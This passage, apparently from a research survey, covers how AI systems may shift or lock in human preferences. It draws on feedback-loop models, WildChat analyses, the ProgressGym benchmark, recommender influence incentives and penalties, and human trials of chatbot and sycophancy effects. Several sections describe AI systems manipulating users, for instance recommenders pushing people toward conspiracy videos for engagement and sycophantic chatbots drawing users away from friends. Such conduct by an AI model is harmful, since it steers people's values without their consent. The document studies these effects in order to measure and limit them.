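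Each side mistakenly treats the other's report as independent evidence. The language model's report already includes what the person told it earlier, so the person counts their own evidence again each time the two exchange reports.

With $N = 101$ there are 100 people. If each person's precision rises by 1 unit, the language model's rises by $100\lambda_1$, and each person's then rises by another $100\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If both weights are 0.05, a quarter of a unit comes back, then a sixteenth, and the total never exceeds 1.33. If both are 0.1, a full unit comes back every time. If both are 0.2, 4 units come back, then 16, and 1,024 on the fifth round. The general threshold is

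$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 = 1$$

Below this threshold, the repeated evidence fades and everyone's estimate converges on the truth. Above it, the weight of the earliest observations grows exponentially while new observations arrive at a steady rate, so the new ones soon stop mattering. Qiu and colleagues prove that the combined estimates then have no chance of converging on the true value. The printed theorem refers to the private averages, but its proof concerns the combined estimates, and the private averages still converge on the truth. They also ran 15 simulations at each of three levels. The groups found the truth at 0.9, approached it with too much confidence at 1.0, and all settled on a false value at 1.1.

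With 100 people, lock-in occurs if both weights exceed 0.1, which seems easy to meet. Even a million users would not make lock-in certain, because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, trust tends to shrink as groups grow. A poll of five million people may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. Lock-in also depends on how the language model weighs its users. If it gives all 100 reports together the weight of one person's, $\lambda_1$ is 0.01, and lock-in would require people to trust the model more than themselves. With a single user, the product of the two weights has to exceed 1, so one side must trust the other more than itself.

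"False" in this theorem also means only "not exactly right", so the error may be small. The average of 100 independent observations is typically off by only a tenth as much as a single one. The danger is greater when people share an early error, perhaps from reading the same mistaken article, or when the facts change later, but the model includes neither possibility. The model is most useful for showing that, above the threshold, people become ever surer of an estimate without learning anything new, and later evidence can't correct it.

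One remedy that follows from the model is to have people report only their own observations, so that the language model counts each one once. In practice, a developer could collect some opinions before people see the system's answer. Fact-checking and sources of knowledge other than users also work against lock-in, but Qiu and colleagues leave open how strongly.

### Simulated opinions

Opinions are harder to model than measurements, so Qiu and colleagues also simulated a discussion. They used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, to play 100 people and a supposed expert whom they consulted. The expert took its opinions from the group. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Another model placed each agent's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

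On all four topics, the group's opinions moved to around 0.1 or 0.9. On the question of whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring, opinions began in two opposed clusters with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, nearly all opinions were around 0.9.

The instructions probably contributed to this. The authority had to pick one of the existing opinions, and the agents had to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words without calling the issue complex. The agents also received no new outside evidence. The simulation therefore shows how a group can come to agree, but not whether good arguments could still have changed its opinion.

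### What happened in real conversations

For evidence about real users, Qiu and colleagues turned to WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They extracted 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with broad themes at the top and specific ideas at the bottom. Their main measure of diversity draws two concepts at random and finds the smallest branch that contains both:

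$$D = 1 - \frac{\log E\big[\,|T| / |T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |T|}$$

$|T|$ is the number of concepts in the whole tree and $|T_{uv}|$ is the number in that branch. $D$ ranges from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for unrelated ones. In a tree of a million concepts, $D$ is 0.5 if two random concepts always share a branch of a thousand. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

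Over the year, the value-laden concepts in messages to GPT-4 became less diverse, while those in messages to GPT-3.5 became more diverse. Both trends were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues also predicted that diversity would start to fall faster whenever a new version of a model, trained on more recent human data, replaced an old one. On the main measure, this happened at all three replacements they could study. Five variants of the measure gave less consistent results. At the last GPT-3.5 replacement, only two of the six measures showed a significant downward turn, and one moved slightly the other way.

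They then followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for date, language and several other factors. After each replacement, these people's concepts became less diverse on all six measures, but the effect was significant on only two. On the main measure, the effect narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.07$). The two significant measures use the same division of concepts into topics, so they are not independent confirmations.

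Several other things could explain these patterns. A new version differs from the old one in its abilities, style and training data, and people may start using it for different tasks. Some users may have moved certain kinds of work from one model to the other. The GPT-4 data has a four-month gap. The method can rule out causes that change gradually, but not something else that changed on the day the new version was introduced. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why diversity fell, and they recommend randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for some users.

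Even a clear fall in diversity would not show lock-in, because people's messages can also become more alike when people find better uses for a chatbot or learn something true. Students who all come to accept that the Earth orbits the Sun have less diverse opinions but can still respond to evidence. The topics people ask about are also a poor guide to what they believe.

Lock-in can also occur without any loss of diversity. If a thousand personal assistants each keep one person committed to a different view, the population's views remain as varied as before, but nobody changes their mind. Qiu and colleagues treat falling diversity as an early sign of lock-in, which is reasonable if a tester also checks whether people still respond to good evidence.

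### A test built from history

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym* to test how training methods cope with values that change over a much longer period. They further trained nine copies of Llama 3, an openly available language model, each on texts from a different century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. Each model is meant to answer as people of its century would have. They convert its answers to moral dilemmas and questions about worldviews into 19 numbers that represent its values, and compare two models by the cosine similarity of their numbers, which is 1 for a perfect match.

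The benchmark has three tasks, and in each of them an AI system learns from one century after another:

- **PG-Follow** scores how well the system matches the values of the current century.
- **PG-Predict** scores how close the system comes to the values of current and later centuries, with more weight on later ones.
- **PG-Coevolve** lets the influence run both ways. The stand-in also learns from the AI system's outputs, and the score depends on how close the stand-in's own values come to those of later centuries.

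Of the methods tested, the first type retrains the system on each century's preferences. The second forecasts preferences by extending recent trends, then trains the system on the forecast.

| Task | Perfect score | Best retraining method | Best forecasting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG-Follow | 8 | 7.03 | 6.95 |
| PG-Predict | 45 | 31.7 | 31.3 |
| PG-Coevolve | 45 | 38.6 | 39.0 |

Forecasting made almost no difference to the best scores. Some versions of both methods did much worse, partly because repeated training left the models unable to follow instructions. *ProgressGym* describes these results as exploratory.

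PG-Coevolve is the most relevant task because it is the only one in which the AI system can slow the change in someone's values. But its scores are hard to interpret, because the stand-in moves towards the next century's values at every step whatever the AI system does. Even a useless system could therefore earn a fairly high score. The benchmark results don't include a run with no AI system, so they don't show whether a score of 39.0 means that the system helped, did nothing or slowed the change.

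The scoring also treats later values as better, even though *ProgressGym* makes no assumption about which values count as progress. A system scores as highly for anticipating a change for the worse as for anticipating the abolition of slavery. *ProgressGym* acknowledges that its stand-ins reflect historical trends only to a limited extent and that the texts have little cultural diversity. The base model was also trained on modern writing before any medieval texts.

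### When circumstances keep changing

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use a simpler model to study what happens when everyone has a personal assistant. A person's values are a point $V$, the values that would best suit present circumstances are another point $E$, and the assistant's estimate of the person's values is $M$. Leaving out social influence and random exploration, each step changes them as follows:

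$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad M \leftarrow M + \mu(V - M)$$

The person learns from circumstances at rate $w$, while the assistant pulls them towards its record of their past values with strength $\alpha$. The second equation is the constant-rate learner from "Fitting a reward model that changes with time". $\alpha$ measures the assistant's influence on the person, although Tomašev and colleagues call it "alignment strength".

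If circumstances drift steadily by $v$ per step, the person ends up trailing them by a constant distance:

$$\frac{v}{w}\Big(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\mu}\Big)$$

At the default values ($v = 0.002$, $w = 0.05$ and $\mu = 0.1$), a person without an assistant trails by 0.04. An assistant with $\alpha = 0.1$ doubles this to 0.08, and one with $\alpha = 0.4$ raises it to 0.20. If the assistant with $\alpha = 0.4$ learns faster, with $\mu = 0.5$, the gap falls to 0.072.

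The person may not notice any of this. The distance between their values and the assistant's estimate settles at $v/\mu$, or 0.02, whatever the value of $\alpha$. People in the model use the assistant more the better it matches them, so they use it more than 99% of the time in all the cases above. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. A high satisfaction score therefore does not show whether the assistant is holding people back.

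They also found that after a large shock, people under weak influence recovered quickly, while people under strong influence were still far behind at the end of the run and kept using their assistants. Under the model's equations with default settings, the remaining distance halves about every 14 steps without an assistant, every 31 steps at $\alpha = 0.1$ and every 89 steps at $\alpha = 0.5$. Once circumstances stop changing, everyone in this basic model eventually catches up, so what Tomašev and colleagues call value lock-in is a long delay.

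The delay has wider effects if people's values also shape their institutions. In an extended model, circumstances change at an outside rate $v_{ext}$ but are also drawn towards the average person's values with strength $\kappa$. Everything then moves at the speed

$$\frac{v_{ext}}{1 + \frac{\kappa}{w}\big(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\mu}\big)}$$

When $\kappa = w$, society changes at half the outside rate if there are no assistants, a third if $\alpha = 0.1$, and a sixth if $\alpha = 0.4$. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation because the assistants slow people down, and people then slow down their institutions.

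Social pressure alone can also make values in this model more alike. If a value of +1 suits one group best and −1 suits the other, very strong social influence brings both groups close to 0, which suits neither. When circumstances are stable, the assistants catch up with their users and don't affect where the users' values end up. This is another reason not to treat falling diversity as proof that an AI system is responsible.

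### The case for a stable target

Tomašev and colleagues prove that, in their model, any steady influence from the assistant makes people worse off when circumstances are drifting. The result follows largely from assuming that $E$ is always worth moving towards and that the assistant knows only about the past. They acknowledge that some shifts are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights, and that holding people to their earlier values could then protect them.

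The same equations can describe a fad. Suppose $E$ moves to a new point for 20 steps and then returns. A person without an assistant moves 64% of the way towards the fad before it ends, compared with 44% with an assistant at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 20% at $\alpha = 0.5$. The property that slowed recovery from a shock is useful here because it limits how far the person follows the fad. However, it also makes whatever the person absorbed fade more slowly. Fifty steps after the fad ends, the person with the stronger assistant is still 9% of the way towards it, compared with 5% for the person without one.

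A stable target can also protect people from manipulation, as the initial-reward objective protects natural Bob, but only if the designer learned the target before anyone had manipulated those people.

Tomašev and colleagues propose reducing the assistant's influence and speeding up its learning whenever a person's values are far from $E$. In their simulations, this frees people quickly after a shock. But the system would need to know $E$. They accept that a real system would have to rely on proxies, and if the proxy were popular opinion, the assistant would stop protecting people just as a fad took hold.

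A waiting period seems more practical. For important choices, a system could keep acting on the old preference until the person has held the new one for a month, unless they ask it to switch at once. This would filter out some fads and delay lasting changes by only a month. It would do little against manipulation that lasts longer, and it would be a poor rule for someone who urgently needs to change course.

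### What a tester should look for

| Case | Test | Sign of lock-in | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, fixed reward model | Have a simulated user begin to doubt an old view halfway through | The system steers the user back to the old view | The system helps the user examine the doubt |
| One person, regular retraining | Switch the system off for some users, chosen at random, before asking again | Users who kept the system repeat their old view much more often | Both groups give similar answers |
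| Many people, one shared model | After each update, show random samples of users good evidence against a common view | Confidence rises without new outside evidence, and people respond less and less | Opinions become more alike, but good evidence still changes them |
| Many people, personal assistants | Compare how quickly people with and without assistants take up well-established new findings | People with assistants take longer while remaining just as satisfied | Both groups adjust at about the same speed |

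The first test needs no real users, so a developer can run it before release. It should include both mistaken and justified doubts, because encouraging every doubt is also a fault.

For the second test, suppose 400 people take part and half of them go without the system for a month. If 90% of those who kept it repeat their old view and 70% of the others do, the difference is 20 points with a standard error of about 4. The system is clearly affecting the answers, but this doesn't show which group is better placed to judge. Some of those who paused may have recovered from a bad influence, and others may have lost a good one. The tester can restore the system, show both groups the reasons each side gave, and ask again some weeks later. If most people then reject the old view, and those who had kept the system say it discouraged them from questioning that view, this is strong evidence of lock-in.

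## Measuring and limiting a system's own effect on preferences

The runner's assistant has shown her a notice for a painting class every morning for a month, and she now runs less and paints more. She might have taken up painting anyway. Measuring how much of the change the assistant caused requires comparing the change with the inaction baseline, which is how her preferences would have changed if the assistant had done nothing.

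Carroll and colleagues define influence by this comparison. A policy $\pi$ influences a person if her cognitive states $\xi^\theta$ develop differently under it than under inaction:

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{noop})$$

An objective has an influence incentive if every optimal policy under it influences the person's preferences. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy videos, showing him a video for one step gives a real-time reward of −100, so the optimal policy leaves him alone. Over two steps, the initial loss and later gain cancel, so showing him videos ties with inaction at 0. The objective then has no influence incentive, because leaving him alone is also optimal, but a system that breaks ties at random may still influence him. Over three steps, showing him videos gives a total reward of +100, so every optimal policy shows them and the objective has an influence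 incentive.

The definition counts any difference from the baseline, however small and whether or not the person would welcome it.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Nobody can observe the same woman with and without her assistant at the same time. Switching the system off for a random sample of users, as in a test for lock-in, gives only an average effect. To estimate the effect on one person, the assistant could randomise over time. Suppose it shows the class notice on a random half of 100 mornings, and she runs on 60% of the mornings without it and 40% of the mornings with it. The difference is 20 points with a standard error of about 10, which is fair evidence that the notice affects whether she runs. But a notice she sees on Monday may still affect her on Thursday, and this comparison would miss that. To detect slow effects, the assistant would have to alternate whole months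 with and without the notice.

It is also often unclear what counts as doing nothing. A news feed has to show something, in some order. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a feed ranked by readers' votes would probably show it. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary. For a chatbot, the alternative might be silence, a search engine, a friend or a competitor's chatbot, and the same conversation could count as a large influence compared with one of these and no influence compared with another.

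Inaction is not always neutral, either. A pupil whose tutor does nothing stays ignorant, and a patient whose therapist does nothing may get worse. The baseline also depends on its starting date. If the assistant has already promoted painting for a year, a baseline that starts today includes that year's influence in the woman's natural state. Carroll and colleagues accept that the baseline is hard to define, and argue that designers should be especially cautious about influence where the baseline is hardest to define.

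### How far ahead the system plans

Designers have often tried to control a system's influence on preferences through its planning horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards it takes into account. Some researchers recommend short horizons and others recommend long ones. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by showing that the horizon affects influence in three ways.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes twenty steps to change someone's mind, a system that plans only five steps ahead can't carry out the whole plan during training. The same limit would stop it from teaching a difficult concept.

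A longer horizon also gives influence more time to raise the total reward, as in Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for simple deterministic problems in which a person has two possible cognitive states and can't return to the first after moving to the second. The person scores each step according to their cognitive state at the time. If some policy earns a higher average reward per step after the change than any policy can earn without it, then maximising total reward over a long enough horizon creates an influence incentive.

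This is because the system loses points only once by changing the person, while the gain continues. If the change loses $C$ points in total and brings $g$ more points per step, it produces a net gain once the horizon is longer than about $C/g$ steps. A change that loses 1,000 points and brings only 0.1 more per step produces a net gain after about 10,000 steps, which a system that makes 100 recommendations a day would reach in a little over three months. The theorem applies whether the change is good or bad for the person. For example, it covers a child who dislikes piano practice at first and later loves playing.

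The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon can account for later losses that a short one misses. Suppose a reader who trusts a site scores ordinary news at 5 and a misleading headline at 8. After a misleading headline she loses trust, and on the next step she scores news at 1 and another misleading headline at 0. One step of ordinary news restores her trust. A system that looks one step ahead shows her a misleading headline when she trusts the site and ordinary news when she doesn't, so its scores alternate between 8 and 1 and average 4.5. Showing ordinary news every time would average 5. For a system that looks two steps ahead, the best plan is news now and the headline next, for a total of 13. If it makes a new plan at every step, it keeps postponing the headline and never shows it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

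In these two toy cases, a horizon of exactly two steps would avoid both clickbait and an incentive to convert Bob, but only by luck. If the damage from clickbait took 100 steps to appear, and converting Bob became worthwhile after ten, every horizon would allow at least one of these problems. A real platform can influence people in many ways, with different delays, and its designers don't know most of the delays. It isn't always clear how far ahead a system plans, either. A system can also change people without planning to, by giving them more of what they chose last time.

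### Penalising the shifts themselves

Another approach is to estimate a system's influence on preferences and penalize it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed doing this before a recommender goes live. They train a neural network to predict each user's next preferences, using records of what users saw and what they chose. The records don't contain preferences, so the method assumes a formula that links preferences to choices (a version of the Boltzmann model) and adjusts the network until the choices it predicts match the real ones.

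The network can then simulate how users would respond to a recommender that nobody has used yet. In each round, the network predicts a user's preferences, the new recommender offers a list, and the simulated user picks an item, which is added to the user's history for the next round. Repeating this for many users estimates how their preferences would change.

The next step is to decide which shifts are acceptable. Instead of defining bad shifts, Carroll and colleagues name a few that they consider fairly safe and measure how far a policy departs from them. One reference point is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences the user would develop with a recommender that shows items at random, which serves as an approximation of having no recommender. The distance from a reference point is

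$$D = \sum_t E\big[\,x_t \cdot u_t^{\pi} - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\,\big]$$

Here $x_t$ describes the item the user picks at step $t$, $u_t^{\pi}$ are the user's preferences under the new recommender, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ are the preferences at the reference point. Multiplying $x_t$ by either set of preferences gives the user's engagement with that item under those preferences. If a viewer comes to score conspiracy videos at 8 but would have scored them at 1 with a random recommender, each such video adds 7 to the distance.

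This measure covers only the items that users pick. If a recommender ended a user's interest in poetry while showing him football, which he had liked all along, the distance would be zero.

To limit the shifts, Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders on the sum of three engagement scores for the same items, based on the user's actual preferences, the initial preferences, and the preferences under the random recommender. Apart from scale, this sum equals engagement minus a third of each distance.

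The method was tested on simulated users. Each user's preferences were represented by a point on a circle, and all users began near the same point. Users chose more predictably at two other points on the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their preferences there.

| Recommender | Engagement by actual preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommender | Sum |
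|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement and drove users towards a single spot. Their eventual choices had slightly negative value by their original preferences. The one-step recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users much closer to both reference points.

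Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this slight, but few companies would accept it willingly. The rise in the sum is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise it.

Those figures use the simulated users' true preferences, which a real company wouldn't have. When Carroll and colleagues used the learned network for both training and scoring, the penalised recommender still ranked first, but the unpenalised one scored 7.17 when its true score was 3.36. This error is worrying even if the ranking is still correct, because it makes the more manipulative system look better than it is.

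The random recommender is also a questionable model of how preferences would change naturally. In the simulation, it too moved users' preferences, towards the opposite side of the circle from the one the trained recommenders favoured. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare users with versions of themselves who could see all available content and decide freely how to develop, but nobody can collect such data. They also designed the simulation so that manipulating users would benefit the recommender, which may not be true in every setting.

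Two years later, in their work on Dynamic Reward MDPs, Carroll and colleagues identified the deeper problem that scoring by natural preferences can itself require harmful influence, as in Derek's case. Several experiments from 2026 have since measured preference shifts in people rather than in simulations, but they did not test a penalty.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas. One came from a 23-year-old who did most of the caring for a younger sibling and had signed a lease two hours away. After writing each piece of advice, participants filled in a questionnaire about what mattered to them. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that set out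 the considerations. The chatbots had instructions to help people think and not to recommend anything.

Compared with the readers, people who had talked with a chatbot shifted towards personal aims and away from social ones. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations ($d$). Most of this difference came from values such as achievement and power. The three chatbots had similar effects.

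Everyone then spent about six minutes advising on the third dilemma without AI. By the end, the difference from the readers was between −0.06 and +0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the shift had disappeared, but with 50 people in each group, a small lasting effect could have gone undetected.

The readers in the comparison group also drifted towards personal aims over the session. Rahman and colleagues would have mistaken this drift for a lasting effect of the chatbots if they had only compared each person's first and last questionnaires. However, the comparison group isn't an inaction baseline, because the readers also saw text written by AI. The conversations also took several minutes longer than the reading, so extra time spent on the dilemma may explain part of the shift.

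### A month of daily conversations

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer trial, carried out with OpenAI. In it, 981 people used ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk about personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could pick both AI and humans.

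| Assigned topic | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Preference for AI rose by 11.6 points after personal conversations and fell by 1.2 after non-personal ones. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so this 12.8-point difference is the effect of the topic, not of having a chatbot. The small drop after non-personal conversations suggests that daily use alone had very little effect on this preference. In the open group, which came closest to ordinary use, preference for AI rose nearly as much as in the personal group.

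The analysis included fewer than two in five of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mostly because the others missed tasks or surveys. If people who disliked confiding in a chatbot were more likely to drop out of the personal group, the true effect is smaller than the measured effect.

Shi and colleagues also found that participants whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were more likely to choose AI at the end. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not randomize the amount of validation. People who were warming to the chatbot may have told it more about their feelings and received more validation in return.

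The same paper includes two shorter experiments in which people chose between an AI and a stranger as a listener, and the researchers then randomly assigned them one or the other for a five-minute chat. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked with the AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a stranger. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking with AI makes people more willing to choose it again. However, about 68% of the AI group had wanted an AI before the chat, so the share rose by only roughly 2 points. In the stranger group, it fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Although the two questions were worded a little differently, most of the gap seems to have come from people who became more willing to choose a person after talking with one. It is hard to be sure without a third group that talked with nobody.

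The change may also have been in people's beliefs. After five minutes with the AI, people rated its emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected. Someone who learns this may want the same understanding as before but have a new idea of where to find it.

### Three weeks of agreement

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to affirm whatever the user already thinks. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied its effects over three weeks with 1,364 Americans. Three groups each discussed personal dilemmas in 12 sessions with a version of GPT-4o set up to agree with them, stay neutral or challenge them. A fourth group had no AI.

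People in all three AI groups rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. The gap between these ratings was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the agreeing version than with the neutral one ($d = 0.19$). Users of the agreeing version were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 versus 5.70, $d = 0.20$), though they spent as much time with others. The shift in advice-seeking appeared early and then held steady. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effects in everyday use may be smaller.

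In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the agreeing version. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. Offering users a choice of styles would therefore not remove this influence.

### How long the changes last

None of these three studies shows that a change outlasts the use of AI. Rahman and colleagues measured people after they no longer had the AI and found that the shift had faded. In the two longer studies, the differences lasted for weeks, but people were still using the chatbots, and the last survey came as the sessions ended. Researchers could test whether the differences persist by surveying the same people again after a month without the chatbot.

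Some evidence suggests that lasting change can occur. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's minds shifted their moral judgements for two weeks. Neutral chats had no effect. Rahman and colleagues also cite long conversations with language models that durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories.

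A brief shift in preferences can matter too. If a chatbot changes someone's priorities just before they decide whether to move to another city, the change may determine where they live even if it fades in half an hour.

### Influence that people want

The conversations about conspiracy theories influenced people just as Bob's videos did, but in the opposite direction. The two are alike under the formal definition, and a penalty on departures from the baseline would discourage both. But much of what people ask of AI is meant to influence them. Someone who hires a language tutor wants to change, and so does someone who asks a therapy chatbot for help with a phobia. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build such systems.

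A designer can partly allow for this in the 2022 method by adding to its list of safe shifts. If the runner asked for help taking up painting, the assistant could add a growing interest in painting to the list and keep penalising other departures. This works for changes that people can describe in advance, but it doesn't help much with changes they come to value only afterwards. A request can also itself result from earlier influence.

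The measurements do not distinguish between the remaining cases. One person who contributed to the 11.6-point rise may have had nobody to talk to and found some relief, while another may have stopped calling her sister, but both would give the same survey answer. Shi and colleagues suggest that chatbots could encourage users in emotional conversations to reach out to other people. That may well be good advice, but it would also influence users, and if it worked, a survey would record a shift in their preferences.

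Knowing the size and cause of a shift still helps a designer decide which changes to ask people about. If the results from the random mornings show that the notices account for most of the runner's move to painting, the assistant can tell her so and ask how she feels about it. She may be glad the notices influenced her, or she may feel that someone else chose her hobby. How much weight to give her answer is a separate question, covered in "Using what people endorse on reflection".

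## Using what people endorse on reflection

The assistant has told the runner that its notices account for most of her move to painting, and she says she is glad of their influence. Several proposals for handling changing preferences give special weight to this kind of answer, on the idea that a preference has more authority if its holder approves of it after informed thought. The main difficulty is that whatever changed her preference may also have changed what she approves of.

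### Wanting to want something

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires from second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as go for a run. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting to want to run. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

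Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain Frankfurt's example of two drug addicts. Both want to take the drug and also want not to take it. The unwilling addict wants the desire to abstain to win. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which desire wins. The two may behave identically, so a system that learned only from behaviour would treat them alike. If it made the drug easier to get, it would work against the unwilling addict.

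People can approve of a preference, of the process that produced it, or, in hindsight, of a whole course of events. The runner might say that she is glad she loves painting, that she is happy with how she came to love it, or that she wouldn't change anything about the past year. A person can approve of one of these and not another. A woman who took up painting after a bad injury may be glad of the hobby but not of the injury, and someone who hired a strict running coach may approve of the coaching and still dislike running. One smoker might pay a hypnotist to help her quit, while another quits because a hypnotist worked on her against her will. Both may be content with what they now want, but only the first chose the process.

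A system shouldn't serve only the preferences that people approve of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) points out that "identifying" with a desire can mean either admitting that it is part of oneself or approving of it. An addict can identify with an addiction in the first sense. The second sense excludes many traits that are truly people's own but that they don't fully approve of. An assistant that used this stricter sense might refuse to play someone's favourite television show because they don't fully approve of watching it.

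### Predicting what a wiser person would want

The most ambitious proposal is to have an AI system work out what people would want if they were wiser. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred has decided on box A, but his "volition" is for box B.

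Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, applies this idea to all of humanity. In his proposal, a very powerful AI system would start from what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had developed further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. This amounts to a privileged-reward objective whose privileged cognitive state nobody has ever been in.

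To carry this out, the system would model people's minds, add the missing facts and thinking time, and reduce the influence of traits they disown. It would also simulate how people affect one another, then find out what the altered models want. Yudkowsky names three reasons to distrust the result:

- **Spread** is high when the prediction could come out in many different ways.
- **Muddle** is high when a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one.
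- **Distance** is high when the result would be hard to explain to the person as they are now.

In a harder example, Fred plans to kill Steve and says it is to protect other people, but he actually hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, his plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition. Where spread and muddle are too high, the system should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

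Yudkowsky sets a much stricter rule for people helping a friend. They should not extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should defer to him. His reasons for the rule are that people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering. An assistant whose only evidence is months of alarm settings should probably follow the same rule.

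Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal an irrational person's goals, takes a more modest approach, starting from views people already hold about their own preferences. These include meta-preferences, such as wishing one cared less about status, and conditional preferences, such as wanting to believe a claim if there are strong arguments for it. A designer could collect these by asking short hypothetical questions, then use the answers to decide how much each ordinary preference should count.

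Suppose Alice's craving for unhealthy food has a strength of 3, her wish to be healthy has a strength of 2, and she says she would rather not have the craving. If the designer gives half weight to preferences that people would rather not have, the craving counts as 1.5 and the assistant refuses to order the food. At 80% weight, the craving counts as 2.4 and the assistant orders it. Alice's meta-preference determines that the craving should count for less, but not how much less, unless she has a view about that too.

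Hypothetical questions also fail when people mispredict their own tastes. Someone who wants apples today may say that she will want apples tomorrow, when she will actually want oranges. She could avoid this problem with a meta-preference that the system follow whatever taste she has at the time. But then the system would also follow any taste it had given her.

### Judging how a preference came about

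Another approach is to examine the process that led to a preference. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one: Values are malleable*, argues that people do more than discover values they already had. On this account, a change of values is genuine if it could have gone differently. For example, Clara once thought that honesty meant not saying false things, but now thinks it also rules out misleading people with true statements. She could have refined the same value in another direction, perhaps by working out when white lies are acceptable. Ammann also draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, in which people pursue something whose value they can so far only partly grasp, such as good cooking or courage.

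In a workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann adds that some changes of value are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how far people direct the change themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it, not on whether the new value is good.

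Ammann illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening carefully and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Finley watches one recommended video after another and becomes obsessed. Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's is not, although they end up with the same taste. Finley's case is unclear because nobody forced Finley to watch the videos, but Finley didn't set out to change either.

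A designer could test this by checking whether the person knew about the influence, whether she could switch it off, and whether the switch worked. But these can't be strict requirements. Alice deliberately made it hard to change course by telling her assistant to refuse her later requests, and most people would accept her right to do that. A standard that only a perfectly independent person could meet would also be useless, since everyone's tastes come partly from parents, friends and advertisers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any plausible standard of basic autonomy has to include most adults.

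### Rules for the system

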